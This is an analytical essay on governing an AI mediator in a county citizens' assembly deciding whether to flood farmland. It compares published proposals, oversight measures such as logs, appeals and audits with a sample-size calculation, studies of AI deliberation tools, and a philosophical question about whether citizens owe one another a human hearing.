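| Proposal | What AI may do | Who chooses and instructs it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberg | Translate, explain documents, check facts, summarise thousands of contributions | Public bodies with their own experts, preferably using publicly governed open-source tools | Staff, procurement rules, capacity to audit, common standards |
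| Chwalisz and colleagues | Transcribe, translate, prompt reflection, write first summaries for people to revise | Commissioning authorities and facilitators, with communities helping to shape the tools | Citizens' practice in deliberating |
| Enríquez and colleagues | Translate, ask questions, moderate, group opinions, find existing agreement | Communities that adapt open-source tools, with AI help optional | Benchmarks for good deliberation, public funding |

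They disagree most about writing the recommendation, which is the job the county wants done. Chwalisz and colleagues would leave it to the residents, who could start from a summary that a facilitator had checked. A 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, used AI in this limited way to give members summaries in their seven languages. Weinberg accepts AI summaries if participants can correct them before officials see them. Enríquez and colleagues would let AI find agreement among statements people have written, but they think AI-written consensus statements risk replacing deliberation.

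The difference between finding agreement and writing it is not entirely clear. Suppose the residents write 300 statements and software ranks them by how much support they get from both town and country. "Farmers should get fair compensation" might come first because nobody objects to it, while a statement about whether to flood the land at all comes fiftieth. The residents wrote every statement, but the ranking has made the main question easy to miss.

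Enríquez and colleagues also adopt Lazar and Manuali's position, from *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), that language models should be kept at a distance from formal decisions and used in wider public discussion. An assembly falls between the two, since it usually cannot make decisions but produces an official document that politicians have promised to consider.

Weinberg recommends adjusting explanations to each participant's background, but also warns that people who receive different material may argue from different facts. A county could reduce this risk by giving everyone the same evidence and letting people ask for a simpler version.

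Weinberg proposes a pass mark that the county could write into a contract. Independent tests would have to show that a tool preserves dissenting and rare views about as well as human summarisers do, and public bodies would not use a tool that failed. This is stricter than requiring a good average score, but the standard depends on how well the human summarisers perform. If hurried officials lose half of the rare views, a tool that also loses half will pass.

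Some of the writers have a stake in the tools they discuss. Jorim Theuns, a co-author of the DemocracyNext paper, co-founded Dembrane, which made the software used in Esch. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland helped write a paper presenting deliberation.io, a platform they recommend as a model. Their advice may still be right, but the county should ask for independent evidence before it buys either product.

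### Instructions, logs and a responsible official

The county could publish the mediator's instructions before the first weekend. This costs almost nothing and makes the county more answerable, because a farmer who reads "focus on points of agreement" can ask why that instruction is there. If the residents also discuss and change the instructions, as a hiring panel might agree on its weights, the result is more attributable to them.

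But a system's instructions show only what someone asked it to do. Parisi's facilitators had neutral instructions and still seem to have shifted donations. Chwalisz and colleagues quote Shutaro Aoyama, who helped develop a reflection tool for Japanese assemblies, making the same point: "Transparency addresses intentional bias; it doesn't solve emergent framing effects." The order of the questions and the wording of a summary can influence people even if nobody intended it.

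Logs would help the county explain a particular result. They should include the transcripts, the mediator's instructions, every draft it discarded and the model version. Someone could use them to find out whether the farmers' objection was missing from a table's summary or was lost when the mediator combined the twelve summaries. The logs would support answerability and provide the evidence that accountability requires.

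Storing recordings of the discussions is cheap, but nobody will go through them without a specific complaint. If each weekend includes six hours of discussion, the twelve tables will produce 360 hours of recordings in total. Recording also makes people less candid. A farmer who is privately thinking of selling up may not mention it with a microphone on the table. Weinberg wants the law to keep such data under the local authorities' jurisdiction and prevent companies from reusing it without democratic approval. The county could also delete the audio once the time for complaints has passed and keep only the drafts.

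Naming an official responsible for the AI mediator secures accountability if the official has some power over it. She needs to be able to read the logs, switch the mediator off and stop the company from replacing the model partway through the assembly. Otherwise she would just take the blame for a system she can't control, like the operators in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The main cost is her salary. Weinberg points out that public bodies struggle to hire and pay people with the necessary technical skills, so a small county might have to share an official with its neighbours.

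### Rejection, rivals and dissent

Enríquez and colleagues want AI help to be optional. A stronger version would let the residents vote to remove the mediator. If they can remove it but choose to keep it, the recommendation is more their own, although Zeiser would add that they have to understand what they are endorsing.

Such a vote could easily be a formality, because residents can't realistically reject the mediator if the county has no one else to write the recommendation. The county would therefore have to keep human writers in reserve, perhaps two for the final weekend, and pay them even if nobody needed them. Residents may also like a mediator that serves them badly, as some of Parisi's participants did. And 92 satisfied people could outvote four farmers whose views the mediator keeps leaving out, so it would be sensible to let any table ask for a human note-taker without a vote of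 the whole assembly.

Two competing mediators could each draft a recommendation from the same transcripts. If one draft leaves out compensation, residents can notice by comparing it with the other, which would be hard with only one draft. Choosing between the drafts for a reason also makes the result more attributable to the residents. A second draft costs the company very little, but if each resident takes half an hour to read it, the assembly spends a combined 48 hours on it.

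The rivals may also share the same tendencies. On *Habermolt*, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users, some people connected agents they ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models. Those agents' opinions were as similar to one another as those of the website's own agents. In the DeliberationBank study, every model summarised minority views less well than majority views. A draft by a human facilitator would probably be a more useful rival than one by a second language model.

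Minority reports protect people who lose the argument. The county could let any four members attach 300 words they wrote without the mediator. The farmers' view would then reach the council in their own words, and they would be answerable for it. But the recommendation would be less united, which would make it easier for the council to pick the part it likes.

However, a minority report can't reveal successful steering. If the mediator's summaries gradually persuade the farmers that their objection is selfish, nobody will be left to write the report. Dissenters at different tables may also never learn that others agree with them, so the county should give them time to meet before the final vote.

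An appeal lets a resident say that a summary misrepresents her and get it corrected. It mainly secures answerability, because someone has to check the record and reply. It can also lead to accountability if the same error keeps occurring. Weinberg would show participants how the system categorised their contributions and give them a way to object.

People may not use a right to correct errors. Of 91 Habermolt users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight changed one, although the site emailed them each week about something their agent had done. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and little depended on the result. But if correction relies on people checking a website, many errors will go uncorrected. In an assembly, a facilitator could read each summary aloud at the table and ask what was missing. Doing this for ten minutes at the end of each day would take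 50 minutes of each table's time over the first five days, and members could correct errors before they reached the final draft.

### How many groups an audit needs

All these controls depend on someone noticing a problem. An independent audit can look for a shift that nobody noticed, usually by comparing groups that use the mediator with groups that don't. This supports accountability because a company or county that knows about a shift has no excuse for ignoring it.

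Suppose the county wants to know whether the mediator changes support for flooding the farmland by 5.5 points, the size of the largest shift in the charity experiment. Assume that the results of different groups have a standard deviation of 20 points, meaning that they typically differ from the average by about that much. The number of groups needed in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5.5²

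The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no shift, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists. With unrounded figures, the answer is 207.6, so the audit needs 208 groups with the mediator and 208 without. The table shows the shifts that an audit with fewer groups could detect with the same reliability.

| Comparison | Groups in each arm | Smallest shift it would reliably detect |
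|---|---|---|
| One assembly with 12 tables | 6 | 32 points |
| A city with 150 meetings | 75 | 9 points |
| A purpose-built test | 208 | 5.5 points |

A single assembly could therefore detect only a very large effect. Even the city that used a facilitator at 150 neighbourhood meetings would need almost three years of meetings to detect a 5.5-point shift. To detect the same shift, the county would need to combine its results with those of 34 similar assemblies, and the company would probably have replaced the model before they had all met.

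The 20-point figure is an assumption, and the number of groups needed depends heavily on it. If groups differed by only 10 points, 52 in each arm would be enough. Asking people's opinions beforehand and measuring how much they changed could also reduce the number. Detecting a shift half as large would take four times as many groups. An audit of many options would also need more groups, though the increase would be smaller. With nine charities and a strict correction for nine tests, it would need about 350 groups in each arm.

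A small audit can also be falsely reassuring. If a company tests 20 groups with its mediator and 20 without, it has only about a 14% chance of detecting a real 5.5-point shift. If it missed the shift, it could truthfully advertise that it had found no significant steering. The county should ask for the margin of error, which here would be about 12 points either way.

A proper test before the first weekend is affordable. 416 groups of three need 1,248 participants. Li and colleagues paid theirs $20 an hour for sessions of about half an hour, so at that rate the participants would cost about $12,500, plus fees and the auditor's time. Several counties could share the bill. But the test would use strangers who type to each other for a few minutes, and the mediator could pass it and still steer an assembly of residents who have spent five weekends together. A shared body would therefore also have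 to keep collecting results from real assemblies. Weinberg suggests that the OECD, which already evaluates deliberative processes, could help set the standards.

Even a perfect audit would leave the county with a decision. Support for flooding the land could rise because the mediator made residents think harder or because its summaries left out the farmers' views. The auditor couldn't tell which from the average change in support, and would have to read some transcripts. The county also has to choose what to compare the mediator with, because one that shifts opinion by five points compared with no mediator might shift it by none compared with a human facilitator.

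### AI representatives or AI preparation

The county could avoid some of these problems by using AI at a different stage. *Habermolt* describes a site where AI agents replace people in the discussion itself. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It regularly checks for new discussions, joins any it judges to be covered by its notes, writes an opinion and ranks the proposed group statements. Agents can also write statements themselves. The site picks the winning statement using the same voting method as the Habermas Machine, and users can change anything their agents have done.

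The case for AI representatives is that people have little time to deliberate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* explains that citizens have few ways to influence decisions between elections. With an AI representative, a busy dairy farmer could be represented in forty discussions instead of attending one.

The results suggest she might not be represented very well. The developers measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means that two texts match in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews. People may also agree with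 each other, but strangers seldom begin so many speeches identically.

Correcting an agent's notes changes what it writes in future, but not what it has already written in other discussions, so a mistake takes more work to repair the more often the agent has spoken for someone. If the farmer discovered that her agent had supported flooding in twelve discussions, she would have to find and correct its statements in all twelve.

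The developers also found that statements acceptable to everyone tended to be vague, while specific ones were more useful to policymakers but lost support. The evidence for the loss of support is mixed. Two AI judges, not the users themselves, estimated whether the most specific statement or an ordinary AI summary suited each user better. One judge chose the specific statement in 26% of cases and the other in 87%.

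The experiment by Li and colleagues used AI only before the discussion, which people then held among themselves. Its 1,173 American participants discussed work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. Beforehand, a chatbot asked some of them what they believed, what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and a third group watched an unrelated video.

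An AI judge using the same model as the chatbot scored each message for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. Groups that used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that watched the video, so about 62% scored higher than the typical video group. Writing alone had no detectable effect, which suggests that the exchange with the chatbot mattered, not just the time to think. The benefit was larger, at 0.38, in groups that included both supporters and opponents of the policy, while groups whose members were all on one side didn't improve.

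This fits Krakauer's test better than most uses of AI, because participants later had to argue without the chatbot. But the discussion followed almost immediately, so the result doesn't show that the skill lasts. Participants who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for their opponents than those who had written alone, but most differences between the conditions had faded by the end of the discussion.

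The chatbot could still steer people's opinions. After the chatbot, 14% of participants had switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral on the policy, compared with 6% after the video. By the end, opinions had shifted by about the same amount and in the same direction in every condition. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot doesn't systematically steer people. That is reassuring, but a chatbot might steer people on some topics and not others, and the roughly 43 groups per condition on each topic may have been too few to detect this.

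Using a chatbot to prepare residents has a practical advantage for the county. If the chatbot gets a resident's views wrong, she can still speak for herself at the table, whereas nobody there would know if a representative speaking in her place had misunderstood her. The county would be answerable for the chatbot's questions, but residents would have to give each other their own reasons.

### Do citizens owe one another a human hearing?

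Some philosophers think something would still be missing even if the mediator passed every audit and summarized the farmers' views as accurately as any person could. Stanford University's *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human* announces a talk in which the political theorist Lowry Pressly asks what citizens lose and gain when machines become their partners in deliberation. Pressly focuses on the experience of citizenship, which most research on AI and democracy neglects.

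*Bearing the Moral Weight*, by Susienka, gives a reason to think that the loss is serious. Susienka argues that people deserve to have life-changing decisions about them made by someone who understands what the decision means for them and accepts the burden of making it. Susienka calls this recognition respect, a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, and holds that people can be denied it even when the AI reaches the same conclusion as human experts. For example, a judge who only reads out a sentence that software chose denies the defendant this respect, even if the sentence is fair.

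Susienka writes mostly about judges and doctors but also covers the duties citizens have to one another, and the argument extends easily to the flood assembly. A farmer whose family has worked the same fields for a century might accept that the town needs them more, and still reasonably want the people who vote to flood them to listen to her first. They could learn her reasons from an accurate paragraph without having to face her. No audit could answer this objection, because an audit measures errors and shifts, and an accurate paragraph has neither.

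Chwalisz and colleagues cite the Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion, where one of the most important moments was when members heard from people whose lives the law had affected. It is hard to imagine a simulated witness having the same effect. The argument also applies to the members who listen. Susienka, following John Dewey, thinks that people who hand over such decisions gradually stop feeling responsible for their society.

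The reply is that most citizens aren't heard by other people now. An assembly of 96 leaves out everyone else in the county, and even its members learn most of what other tables think from someone's summary. Tessler and colleagues describe a conflict among broad participation, serious deliberation and political equality, in which more of one often means less of another. A deaf resident who needs captions, or a farm worker who speaks only Romanian, may be able to take part and be heard by other people only because of AI.

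Taiwan has combined discussion between people with AI mediation. In 2024, scammers were using AI-generated adverts with the faces of trusted public figures to cheat people out of their money. The government texted a random sample of citizens and invited a representative group to discuss what to do. According to an organiser's account in The Renovator, people talked in small groups, AI transcribed and combined their discussions, and the resulting proposals were concrete enough to become law.

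The argument from scale is convincing when people would otherwise go unheard, but much less so inside the assembly. If each of the 96 residents addressed the whole assembly for three minutes, it would take less than five hours out of five weekends. For 10,000 people it would take 500 hours, and nobody would listen to the end. A county that uses AI to read 10,000 written comments is therefore not depriving anyone of a hearing they would otherwise have had. But letting a mediator speak for four farmers sitting in the same room would save about twelve minutes and deprive them of a hearing they could have had.
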